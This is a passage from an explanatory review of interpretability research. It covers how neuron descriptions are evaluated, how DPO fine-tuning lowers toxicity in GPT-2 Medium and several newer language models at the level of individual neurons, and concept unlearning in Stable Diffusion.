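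Gur-Arieh and colleagues later asked a similar question about newer models, using a different test. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they included descriptions that another group had selected from several candidates by simulation score. These did best at predicting what activates a neuron, passing 89.8% of the time, but descriptions based on output did better at predicting what the neuron makes the model write. Choosing descriptions more carefully by their fit to inputs hadn't removed the problem. *FADE* (2025) accordingly scores a description's fit to a unit's activations separately from its fit to the unit's effect on the output. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls tests of that effect the most rigorous.

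### Preference tuning against toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a case where fine-tuning clearly changed a model's behaviour. They trained GPT-2 Medium to produce less toxic text, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log P-\beta\log N)\big]$$

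$P$ is the fine-tuned model's probability for the preferred continuation divided by the base model's, and $N$ is the same ratio for the rejected continuation. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the difference counts. Training therefore raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text. The researchers generated 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

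In one study, researchers looked for neurons that promote toxicity by training a probe to distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments, with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 neurons whose outgoing weights pointed closest to the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted swear words or insults. This method selects neurons by their likely effect on the output, so the study doesn't show whether the neurons' top-activating inputs changed.

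On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 after fine-tuning. The weights barely changed, and each part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons still promoted the same words, but the leading ones had become less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that small changes in earlier layers had added up, so that the prompts no longer activated these neurons strongly. They also reported that toxicity returned when they reactivated some of the neurons in the fine-tuned model, though not to their exact old activations.

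That does not show how much of the improvement came from the toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, ran the insertion test on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. They used outgoing weights to select the 256 most toxic neurons in each base model, then fixed each one at its average activation after DPO. They repeated this with a much larger set of neurons, described below. Their scores are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, who used a different toxicity classifier.

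| Model | Base model | After DPO | Base model with 256 toxic neurons changed | Inserted share | Base model with the larger set changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The 256 toxic neurons reproduced less than a quarter of the improvement in every model. A narrower group, the 3 to 59 neurons per model whose favoured words included toxic ones, reproduced between 0.4% and 19.7% of it.

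To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction had fallen:

$$\Delta_i=\frac{(a_i\mathbf{v}_i-a_i'\mathbf{v}_i')\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}$$

Here $a_i$ is neuron *i*'s average activation before DPO and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its vector of outgoing weights, $a_i'$ and $\mathbf{v}_i'$ are the same quantities after DPO, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction of the toxicity probe. The contribution fell for 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and rose for the rest. The neurons whose contributions fell are the larger set in the table, which includes neurons that promote toxicity and became less active, and neurons that oppose it and became more active. Changing the whole set reproduced about 85% of DPO's improvement in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and more than 100% in the other two models. The improvement could exceed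 DPO's because the set left out the neurons that had shifted towards toxicity.

This is good evidence that the most toxic neurons were not enough to account for the effect, but weaker evidence about how widely the effect was spread. The larger set contained every neuron that had moved in the helpful direction, so together they would be expected to lower toxicity. The experiment shows that 256 neurons were too few and that more than half of all neurons were roughly enough. Researchers could narrow this range by ranking the neurons by $\Delta_i$ and inserting their new activations in steps until toxicity stopped falling.

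The shares also depend on what else has changed. Yang and colleagues divided the larger set into four groups and added them one after another. In Llama, the groups were almost equal in size, but the first lowered the toxicity score by 0.008 and the last by 0.113. The last group may have had a larger effect on its own, or its effect may have depended on the others changing first. Fixing neurons at an average also removes their varying response to individual tokens, so the test can't show what happens when a neuron keeps the same average but responds to different words.

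The two studies' results are compatible. Reactivating toxic neurons in the fine-tuned model can bring toxicity back even if silencing them in the base model removes little of it, as in the example where either of two units could produce an insult. Yang and colleagues inserted activations only into the base model. Giving the same 256 neurons their exact old activations in the fine-tuned model would measure what share of the toxicity they restore.

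### Dogs without the "dog" neurons

A model can retain a concept after losing the neurons thought to represent it. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from written prompts. When they switched off all 14 "concept neurons" they had identified for dogs, the model still drew dogs.

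These "neurons" are individual weights in the layers that connect the prompt to the image, not units in the usual sense. The researchers found them without using top-activating inputs. They generated an image from a prompt and used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well the two matched. They then calculated how sensitive the score was to each weight and kept the weights whose sensitivity was more than two standard deviations above average.

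Switching off 23 such weights for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style, but it also damaged images of unrelated subjects, such as a realistic portrait of a man. Mansi and colleagues suggest that the weights for Van Gogh also carried information about other concepts, and that information about dogs was spread across the network. The evidence is a set of example images, with no count of how often dogs appeared and no measure of how much other images worsened.

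The number 14 also depends on the cut-off. In a separate test, the method selected 34 weights with a cut-off of one standard deviation, 15 with two, and 7 with three. A looser cut-off might have included enough weights to stop the model drawing dogs, though it could also have done more damage to other images. The set of selected weights changed after every step of fine-tuning, so a list made before training would soon have been out of date.
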